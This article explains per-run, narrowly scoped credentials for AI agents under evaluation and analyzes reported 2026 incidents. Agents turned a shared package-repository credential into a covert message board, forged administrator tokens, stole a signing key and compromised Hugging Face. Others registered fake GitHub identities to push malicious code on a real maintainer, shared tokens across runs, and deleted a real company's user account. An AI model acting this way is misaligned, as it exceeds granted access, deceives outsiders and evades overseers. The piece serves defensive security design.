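# Temporary identities and credentials for AI agents under evaluation

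## What an evaluation run is, and how computers grant it access

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and use other computer systems as well as write text. Developers, government institutes and outside testers evaluate agents by giving them problems to solve. Most of these problems require access to resources such as source code, software packages or sometimes a machine the agent has to attack or defend. The services that hold these resources require a credential, which is data, such as a password, key or token, that they accept as proof of identity or permission. A temporary credential for an agent under evaluation works for one attempt at one problem and stops working when the attempt ends.

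The easy alternative is to let the agent use the existing credentials of an engineer, a team or a whole institution. The agent then has inherited access, meaning it can reach whatever those credentials open, whether or not the problem requires it. In several incidents in 2026, agents under evaluation used credentials that nobody had meant them to use. Most of the methods for preventing this come from ordinary computer security, and some are fifty years old.

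An evaluation consists of one or more tasks, each a single problem for the agent to solve. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a retry is a new run. (*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the word "trial" instead.) Evaluators repeat tasks because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, and they analyze the results on the assumption that the attempts are separate. For example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its runs will pass three out of three with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, only if nothing carries over between runs. However, in some internal evaluations, Anthropic found its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history left behind by earlier attempts.

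### From sandbox to score

A run whose task is to repair a fault in a software library called `calendar-lib` might be named `repair-042-7c1e90ab`, which joins the task's name, `repair-042`, to eight random characters. Meridian Labs, which develops sandbox add-ons for evaluators, uses a similar pattern so that repeated attempts never share a name.

The harness is the evaluator's software that starts a run, passes the agent's actions to tools, and stops the run. It creates a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the agent's code runs. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the framework's documentation, every problem in an evaluation gets its own sandbox, even when many problems share one sandbox definition. The harness copies in the necessary files, then runs the setup script if there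 is one. If the evaluator supplies no settings for the sandbox's containers, Inspect generates a configuration with no network connection. An evaluator's own configuration replaces the generated one entirely. Docker Compose, the tool that reads the configuration, allows outbound internet access by default, so the agent will be online if the evaluator leaves out the one line that disables it.

The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. In Inspect, the tool's own code runs in the harness, outside the sandbox, and only the commands that the tool issues run inside. A sandbox without network access therefore stops a shell command from reaching the internet, but not a web-search tool that runs in the harness. Credentials can also be kept inside or outside the sandbox. The agent's code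 may be able to read and copy a key stored inside, but if the harness holds the key, the agent can only request actions that use it.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network. When network access allows a request to reach a service, credentials determine what the service does with it.

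When the agent finishes, it leaves a file, which for a repair is usually a patch listing the lines of code to change. The task description has to state where the file belongs. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that an agent could fail because the tests look for a script at a location the task never specified. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

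The grader comes last, and it can be program code, another model or a person. Code is usually enough to grade a software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked. Anthropic also advises evaluators to keep a working reference solution for every task, to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader works correctly. This is good advice, but it means that a complete answer is stored somewhere on the evaluator's systems while the agent is looking for one.

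Afterwards, Inspect removes the sandbox's containers and networks. An interrupted cleanup can leave them behind, and evaluators sometimes keep them to study what went wrong.

### What each party has to trust

The evaluator, the person or institution that sets the tasks and acts on the scores, needs to trust that a high score reflects skill. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call any solution cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation. Giving an agent access that the task does not need creates one such gap.

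The harness has more power than anything else in the run, since it starts the sandboxes and often has to reach the reference solutions. Nothing inside a sandbox must be able to alter it. Inspect therefore blocks sandboxes by default from writing to folders on the host computer. UK AISI explains that a malicious agent could otherwise rewrite the configuration and give later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended. The institute also says that a sandboxed agent might one day use injection attacks to get at Inspect's own code, and describes its defences against this as work in progress.

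The issuer sits between the harness and the outside systems, where it checks a run's identity and grants its credentials. It has to trust the harness's information about which run is starting, and it must not take that information from the agent. The services are the systems that the run calls, such as the source code server or the store for output files. They receive only a request with a credential attached, so their decisions can be no more reliable than the issuer's. The grader has to trust that the file it scores is the one this run produced.

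Anthropic's rule is that an agent that follows the instructions correctly should be able to pass the evaluation, so its permissions must be sufficient for the work. But nobody else in the arrangement should have to rely on the agent. In their survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) assume only that language models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that they are malicious. A model's request is then an input to the access decision, which another component makes.

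### Authentication and authorization

When a computer decides whether to grant access, authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. The terms go back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. Its glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent making a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions, and is therefore the unit of accountability. If forty runs share one account, the account is the principal, and a log of its requests cannot show which run made each request.

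Either part can fail while the other works. The server that holds `calendar-lib` may correctly identify a request as coming from run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` but return the reference solution because no rule prevents it. Or the server may have a rule that only the grader can read reference solutions, but the agent gets one by presenting the grader's credential.

Saltzer and Schroeder described two ways to organise authorization. In a list-oriented system, each protected object has a list of the principals who may use it. In a ticket-oriented system, each principal carries unforgeable tickets, and whoever presents the right ticket gets access, as with a door key. Tickets are quick to check, but the system checking a ticket has no record of how the holder got it, which makes accountability harder to establish. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems combine the two approaches. A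 guard with a list issues temporary tickets, as a credential issuer does for evaluation runs, and simpler guards accept them.

### Passwords, keys, tokens, accounts and signatures

A password is a secret string that proves a claimed identity. Its basic weakness, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, is that the holder has to expose it to use it, and anyone who intercepts it can use it too.

An API key does the same job for programs. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The customer's program attaches the key, typically a long random string, to every request. Surapani and colleagues list the drawbacks of keys that stay the same for months or years. Such a key tends to give access to a whole account, people revoke it manually and irregularly, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program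 that has the same key.

A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. API keys are bearer tokens in this sense, but the term more often refers to tokens that an issuer creates on request with a scope and an expiry. The scope defines which actions and resources the token permits, and the expiry is when the token stops being valid. Scopes can be less precise than they look. Under OAuth, the common standard for such tokens, a scope like `email.send` lets a program send mail without restricting the recipients or the task.

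A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The program needs a secret, such as a key or token, to use the account, and the account determines what that secret gives access to. Service accounts suit software that behaves the same way each time it runs. For example, an administrator setting up an account for a backup program can list in advance what the program will access. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it goes, and Surapani and colleagues stress that untrusted material it has just read influences those choices.

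A digital signature proves where a message came from without revealing a secret. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the exact content of the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and message belong together. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails. An issuer could sign a statement that run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` may read `calendar-lib` until three o'clock, and the server could verify it without contacting the issuer. The signature keeps the agent from editing the statement but doesn't prevent copying, so a signed token is still a bearer token unless the service also makes the caller prove that it holds a private key of its own. Surapani and colleagues note that even this stronger kind of token proves only possession. It doesn't show whether the model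 is using the token for the approved purpose.

### Least privilege, and why permissions follow jobs

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege limits how much access any of these credentials should give. Under it, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The idea was already in circulation when they wrote. In *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about an early time-sharing system, Saltzer (1973) credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because when someone misuses a privilege there are fewer programs to check.

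Another principle in the 1975 paper, fail-safe defaults, holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone with a legitimate need, who complains. If the system allows access by default, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed. A sandbox that goes online when a line is missing from its configuration has this problem.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant "the job" narrowly. They imagined a user with access to valuable information logging in as a different principal, without that access, to do unrelated work and so prevent accidents. Few organisations ask this of their staff. They usually use role-based access control, in which permissions attach to a role such as analyst or engineer, and each person receives everything the role might ever need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*,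 Noyan (2026) attributes this practice to the time and coordination needed to change a person's permissions for every task. He argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can read to work out the permissions when somebody assigns the work. This looks even easier for evaluations, because the evaluator wrote or chose the task and has usually watched at least one reference solution succeed.

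### The running example

The agent needs very little access to repair `calendar-lib`. It has to read the library's repository, which stores the source code and version history, but only at the version that contains the fault. It also has to download the packages the library depends on from an internal mirror, which is the institution's own copy of public software, and write one patch file.

| Resource | Name | What run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` may do |
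|---|---|---|
| Repository | `calendar-lib`, version `4f2a91c` | Read |
| Package mirror | `pkg-mirror` | Download approved packages |
| Output location | `outputs/repair-042-7c1e90ab/fix.patch` | Write this one file |
| Reference solution | `solutions/repair-042` | Nothing |
| Other runs' files | Everything else under `outputs/` | Nothing |
| Institution's storage | `lab-storage` | Nothing |

A retry would start from the same version of the repository but have a new name, such as `repair-042-e85d2f16`, and its own folder under `outputs/`.

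The limits in the first two rows guard against something models have already done. When Hamin and Edelman searched their center's past transcripts, they found models solving SWE-bench Verified tasks by looking up newer versions of the code on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, or by installing them with a package manager. A later version of a library often contains the fix the agent is supposed to devise. They counted successes of this kind in at least 0.1% of the logs. So the run may read version `4f2a91c` but nothing after it, and `pkg-mirror` must not offer later releases of `calendar-lib`.

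The harness could copy the repository into the sandbox beforehand and collect the patch itself afterwards, so the agent would need no credential for either step. For a task this small, that may well be the best design. It becomes awkward when the material is large, when the run uses several machines, or when nobody knows in advance which packages the agent will need. In those cases, the agent or the harness has to call services during the run.

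Reusing an existing account at that point is a tempting shortcut that can give the agent too much access. Suppose the institution's harness uses a service account called `eval-runner`, which can read every repository and reference solution, write anywhere under `outputs/`, and archive results in `lab-storage`. The account has these permissions for good reason. But if the harness places a key for `eval-runner` in the sandbox so that the agent can fetch its packages, the agent gets the same permissions, and the last three rows of the table are no longer true.

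## Inherited and leftover access in the evaluation incidents of 2026

An agent that repairs `calendar-lib` with a key for `eval-runner` has inherited access. The access existed before the run began, and nobody decided that this run needed it.

Access is shared when two or more runs use the same credential or account. This makes it harder to tell from the service's logs which run did what, and the service can't cut off one run without cutting off the rest. Shared access can be narrow. For example, the institution could create a new account that can only download packages from `pkg-mirror` and give its key to every run. The runs would then share an account without any agent inheriting a staff member's permissions.

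Leftover access consists of accounts, keys, tokens or files from an earlier run that still give access in a later one. For example, if the agent in run `repair-042-7c1e90ab` saves a token in a folder on `pkg-mirror`, and the agent in the retry, `repair-042-e85d2f16`, finds it while it is still valid, the retry has access it would not have had without the first attempt. A file counts as leftover access only if it contains a working credential or the means to make one. The old version history that Claude examined in Anthropic's internal evaluations doesn't qualify, because it revealed information without giving access to anything.

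The word "earlier" needs care because evaluators often start many runs at once. If one agent gives another a token while both are running, the two runs share it. If the token still works after the first run ends, it becomes leftover access. Cancelling a run's credentials when it ends prevents leftover access, but doesn't stop agents in simultaneous runs from sharing credentials before then.

A key for `eval-runner` can fit all of these definitions. An agent that receives the key has inherited access. If two agents receive it, they have shared access. If one of them hides a copy for a later run, that copy is leftover access.

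In July 2026, agents under evaluation at the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents under evaluation at UK AISI acted against real people on the open internet. Most accounts of the two incidents focus on the hacking and the deception. There is less to say about the credentials, but they show how well the definitions apply to real cases.

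### One credential for many workloads

Most of what is known about the credentials in the first incident comes from OpenAI's subsequent technical report. The company's research environment gave each run its own container as a sandbox. To keep the containers off public package sites, OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. Artifactory did the job that `pkg-mirror` does in the running example. Although the containers were separate, many research workloads shared a reader's credential for Artifactory, intended for fetching packages.

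OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its network controls were meant to reduce. A credential shared by many workloads makes that activity harder to attribute.

Agents wrote the first known file to the repository on 20 April and the first message on 12 May. The agent that left the message was in training, which took place in the same environment as the evaluations. It needed a protein database file it couldn't reach and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the repository found notes like this and began adding their own.

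The agents built what OpenAI calls a message board. They used the shared credential as OpenAI had issued it and did not exploit any vulnerability. Authentication and authorization both worked, in the sense that the credential was valid and the repository's rules permitted what the agents did. However, OpenAI had not intended the agents to use the credential to talk to each other.

By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

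Other workloads had permission to reach the web through a controlled cache, and agents in them obtained credentials unrelated to OpenAI. On 13 May, one agent used a Hugging Face user token that was already public. On 26 May, agents found six public tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a relay for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in, but the activity shows that agents were using strangers' bearer tokens well before then.

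### From reader to administrator

On 26 June, an agent used the shared reader credential and a flaw in an old part of Artifactory's token service to obtain a validly signed administrator token. A different agent then used that token to create a lasting user account. Both agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's chronology lists two new accounts with administrator powers, created 13 and 22 minutes after the token, though the company's main narrative mentions only one.

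An account of this kind is harder to remove than a token with an expiry, because it generally stays until somebody notices and deletes it. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents used their new access to install extensions that ran commands under Artifactory's own service account. They also passed credentials to one another on the message board.

OpenAI could have stopped this early. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised account and the extensions, took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

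On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the token service and brought a rebuilt repository online. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July and messaging between agents on 8 July.

The new board held its messages in the names of folders instead of in files, so agents could post without the old credential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents could create these folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory's makers did not design it to keep users' activity apart. OpenAI had therefore removed one way of writing to a shared space, but every agent that needed packages could still reach that space.

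There was also a kind of carry-over, from training, that changing credentials could not have undone. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the July activity while the earlier board and its route to the internet were open. The company found that training had in some cases rewarded improvised communication between agents, and it thinks this probably made using Artifactory as a board more obvious to the model later. A learned habit is not access by any of the definitions above, but it can lead later runs to look for access in the same place.

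On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt repository that were valid for one year. Anonymous access has the same defect as a shared account, because the service can't distinguish between callers. The long expiry made this worse, since the tokens could have outlasted the agents' runs by months. The repairs did keep the agents from regaining administrator privileges for a time. According to OpenAI's chronology, later attempts failed until the agents found a different flaw on 13 July.

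*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of agent security incidents at three AI companies, criticizes OpenAI for resuming its cyber evaluations before it had connected the shared messaging and the repeated probing of boundaries in a single account of the incident. OpenAI concedes part of this, saying that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when the repository went back into service, even though responders had described it on 27 June.

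### Other people's credentials

From 8 July, agents could again reach the internet through Artifactory, and the credentials they used increasingly belonged to outsiders. On 9 July, they found login details in a public archive of pasted text. The details were for a storage account belonging to a user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents used the account until 13 July to store files and further credentials.

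On 10 July, an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave write access to the site and posted them on the message board. The tokens were then available to every agent that read the board, including agents in evaluations that had not yet begun.

The next day, an agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers to disclose its own credentials, which were on the board within half an hour. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, without needing to break into the server itself.

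What the agents gained from stolen credentials depended on what Hugging Face had allowed each server's identity to read. Another GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production server, which let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused when it asked for secrets from the wider cluster. An agent running the internal research model used a token from a different compromised server to read the secret for a central access-management tool, and that secret led to an administrator's view of a whole cluster.

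On 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's Artifactory again and stole its signing key, the private key it uses to sign access tokens. Losing this key is more serious than losing an administrator password, because a service that checks a token's signature can't distinguish the rightful issuer's tokens from those a thief signed with the same key. The agents forged an administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

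### The key that stayed behind

Six days later, on 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run found the stolen key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The earlier agents had also left what was needed to decrypt the key, along with code for forging tokens. The later agents used these files to make a new administrator token and regain control of the repository.

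This is the clearest example of leftover access in the two incidents. The agents of 19 July used a different internal model from the one behind most of the earlier activity, and they had not stolen the key. The files let them create a new credential at any time, so they did not need a surviving account or a hidden program. They then obtained credentials for OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 entries in the service where the company stores its secrets.

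An alert about unusual activity by Artifactory's identities brought in responders the same day. In the early hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's chronology gives creation dates for only three administrator accounts, so most of the 22 appear only in the total. Deleting accounts could not have been enough while the stolen key remained valid. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage, and eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment.

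### METR's numbers and their limits

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board reached only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these experiments, but OpenAI had meant to isolate all of them from each other. The agents on the board traded information, and some with exactly the same task found each other and formed teams, so an evaluator can hardly treat their 1,200 runs as separate attempts.

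The agents could detect each other before any of them had written a message. They all fetched packages from one Artifactory instance, which did not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could notice traces of what others were installing. Separate credentials alone would not have hidden those traces.

Many of the agents had tasks that probably could not be solved as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents sought access to Hugging Face that no legitimate solution required. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to find solutions, whereas METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

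For METR's short investigation, two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not investigate the training episodes in May or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They worked from the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which did not capture all of the relevant activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

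METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The size of the message board therefore has independent support, but readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI for the administrator token of 26 June and the leftover key of 19 July. OpenAI says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

### An account that agents made for themselves

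UK AISI's incident started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own. This one involved no shared institutional credential. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, on two simulated networks and with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that exceeded the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

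The totals are a poor basis for comparing the two models. The institute says the actions cluster into a few connected episodes, most of them due to a single agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that nobody has established that the two models worked under matching conditions.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison, who quotes the institute's technical report at length, was surprised that the agents worked without any network sandboxing, but not that they attacked real targets in those conditions (Willison, 2026). None of the agents broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. They reached the outside services through accounts they had opened themselves, not through staff accounts.

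In the most serious run, an agent registered GitHub accounts under invented identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent had wrongly concluded that the maintainer's project was part of the exercise. The maintainer refused. The agent also briefly gained access to a container where a suspicious member of the public was testing its code. It searched the container for GitHub tokens but found none.

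A separate Mythos 5 run produced the shared access. Its agent had a GitHub account and a personal access token, which lets any program that holds it act for the account's owner. According to The Hacker News, the agent deliberately published the token on a public page. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found and used it. The first agent could then have replaced the token to shut them out, but instead it left them a file of instructions on how to behave.

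According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, another summary of the technical report, the newcomers then took control of the account and used a shared repository as a message board. Four runs that the institute had meant to keep separate, involving models from two companies, were now acting through one account.

Accounts of the first agent's motive differ. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent published the token so that other agents on the same test could find and reuse it. The Hacker News says the agent published it because it was using GitHub as a channel for controlling its own attack software. If so, the sharing was at least partly a by-product. The agent's later instructions suggest that it came to accept the other agents' presence, whatever it first intended.

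By the definitions above, the runs shared this account while the first agent was still active, as it evidently was when it wrote to the newcomers. For any run that continued after the first one stopped, the account was leftover access. It had never belonged to the institute or its staff, so it was not inherited access in the sense used here, although Chaos Labs calls it "inherited".

It also mattered that the account was on GitHub, outside the sandbox. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed traffic leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but shutting down a sandbox doesn't cancel a token that GitHub has issued. GitHub suspended the account and worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left on GitHub's site.

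UK AISI's planned changes mostly concern the network and the monitoring of runs. This is reasonable because the institute can control which sites its agents reach but not which credentials those sites issue. It now requires a positive reason to give an evaluation internet access. The Hacker News reports that work on a list of permitted sites had been on hold since April while the institute built harder challenges. By October, according to Anthropic, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. In its follow-up that month, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

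### Where each item of access came from

The table sorts the items by how agents first obtained them. "Granted" access is what the evaluator deliberately gave to a run. Access is "shared" if the evaluator gave many runs the same credential, or if a service treated them all as one anonymous caller. "Left over" access is access that an earlier run produced. "Found in public" covers outsiders' credentials that were already exposed, and "forged" covers tokens that agents made, or tricked a service into making, without authority.

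Some of the access fits none of these descriptions and needs separate entries. Agents stole credentials from Hugging Face's servers and registered accounts under names they made up.

| Item of access | Origin | Would a credential for each run have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: package repository credential, May to early July | Shared | Yes |
| OpenAI: administrator token, 26 June | Forged | No |
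| OpenAI: administrator accounts created by agents | Left over | No |
| OpenAI: one-year anonymous tokens, 9 July | Shared | Yes, if the repository refused anonymous requests |
| OpenAI: Organization 1 account, 9 July | Found in public | No |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face user tokens, May and 10 July | Found in public | No |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face production credentials, 11 to 13 July | Stolen | No |
| OpenAI: tokens made with stolen signing keys, 12 to 19 July | Forged | No |
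| OpenAI: signing key recovered on 19 July | Left over | Yes, if each run could read only its own files |
| UK AISI: internet access | Granted | No |
| UK AISI: accounts on GitHub and other sites | Registered by agents | No |
| UK AISI: GitHub token on a public page | Shared by an agent, then left over | No |

The origin of a credential can change as it moves between runs. The agent that discovered the 14 Hugging Face tokens found them in public, but an agent that read them on the board a day later got them from another run. The signing key counted as stolen on 13 July and as leftover access on 19 July. An investigator who asks only how the last agent got a credential will miss the earlier failure that made it available.

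Internet access is the only item in the table that was granted, and it needs no credential. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI describes issuing a credential for only one run, so the incidents don't show how well that would have worked. The last column is based on reasoning about each item.

If each run had had its own credential, Artifactory could have recorded which run wrote the first note on 12 May, and the responders on 27 June could have cut off the offending runs without disturbing the others. The message board might still have appeared, since permission to install packages was enough to write on the July version. Narrower credentials alone would probably not have prevented it.

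The two conditions in the table matter in practice. A repository that issues separate credentials but still accepts anonymous requests leaves the old access in place. The agents in the 19 July incident needed no credential to read the stolen key, because the cache was open to anyone. If Artifactory had required a run's identity and shown each run only its own files, they could not have recovered the key there. Replacing the key after the theft would also have made the files useless, but nobody at OpenAI knew about the theft at the time.

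Forged access is harder to prevent. The flaw of 26 June let a reader gain administrator access, and a reader's credential issued for a single run might have worked just as well while it was valid. The resulting accounts would also have outlasted that credential, because the repository stored them as separate users. A stolen signing key is even worse, because a thief could also use it to forge credentials for individual runs.

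The evaluator did not issue the items that agents found in public, stole or registered, and it cannot revoke them. It can restrict where its agents' requests go, but only the owner or the service can cancel a credential. When OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials found in the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

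## The argument for giving each run its own limited access

The case for giving every run its own narrow credential rests mainly on reasoning, because the incidents of 2026 offer no example of it. The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators hold evaluations because they do not yet know how an agent will behave.
2. A credential gives its holder the same power whatever the holder intends.
3. Access that the task does not need can spoil the measurement, even if it harms nobody.
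4. When runs share a credential, a service's logs do not show which run acted, and nobody can withdraw the access from one run alone.

The agent's unknown behaviour, the power of credentials and the risk to the measurement are reasons to keep a credential's scope narrow. The problems with sharing credentials are a reason to give each run its own, however narrow the scope.

### Behaviour that nobody can yet predict

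An institution usually gives an employee access based on a record, such as references and past work. An agent under evaluation has little or no record, and the evaluation is meant to add to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise explains that safety testing comes before release because the developer doesn't yet know what the model can do.

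The way evaluators run tests also makes trouble more likely. In cybersecurity evaluations, they often switch off the released product's safeguards because these would block the behaviour they want to measure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

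Across tens of thousands of runs, even rare behaviour is likely to occur. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in in a batch of 50,000 would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^50,000, or about 88%. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same task, so the risk is much more concentrated than this calculation assumes, but an evaluator can't tell beforehand which task will lead to a break-in.

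Earlier testing does not rule out serious misconduct either. Anthropic audits its models before release but concedes that the audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as it found in these runs.

### Are instructions enough?

An evaluator might accept all this but tell the agent what it must not touch instead of limiting its access. Anthropic's incidents are useful evidence about this approach because the company later replayed parts of them with different instructions.

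All four incidents, including one that Anthropic found after its first review, happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent breaks into a fictional organisation's machine to retrieve a secret called a flag. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

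In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. The agent recognised that the website was real, but it thought the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise's network and the names matched. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. In three other runs, the agent made the same mistake about the same company.

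Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation. In 89% of its answers, the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the authorisation did not.

The researchers also used resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what came before, and counting how often it takes a certain action. They tried three additions to the Opus 4.7 transcript.

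| Addition to the transcript | Share of replays in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Clues about authorisation made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none, because the model already accepted that. With the banner in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading, and only 2% of replays involved changing data, scanning or trying to get past a login, down from 21%.

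This is good evidence that clear instructions work, at least when the model reads them just before it acts. The effect can fade quickly. In another of the incidents, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install their software, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed that transcript with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped 40% of the time if three of its own turns followed the reminder. The original session lasted almost 1,900 actions.

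Anthropic then built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for the newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results still show that models don't reliably stay within a stated scope when the task can't be solved inside it.

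After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when OpenAI replaced the short, generic prompt it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of its coding product. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt's wording. If a hundredfold reduction applied to the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would still have taken part.

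Evaluators should still give instructions. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to state in every prompt what is in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false. But a permission check works the same way on the agent's thousandth action as on its first, whatever the agent has since concluded about its situation.

### The same power for any holder

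In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used up a substantial amount of its credit. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information. The key gave the attackers the same access it gave METR's staff, and the loss was mostly money because the key was for publicly available AI models.

The same applies to an agent that misunderstands its task. Opus 4.7 apparently believed it had permission when it deleted the account. An evaluator who asks only whether an agent is likely to be malicious will therefore underestimate the risk, because a mistaken agent, or an honest one that follows instructions planted in a web page, can do as much with a credential as a hostile agent can. The credential's scope sets the same limit on what all three can do.

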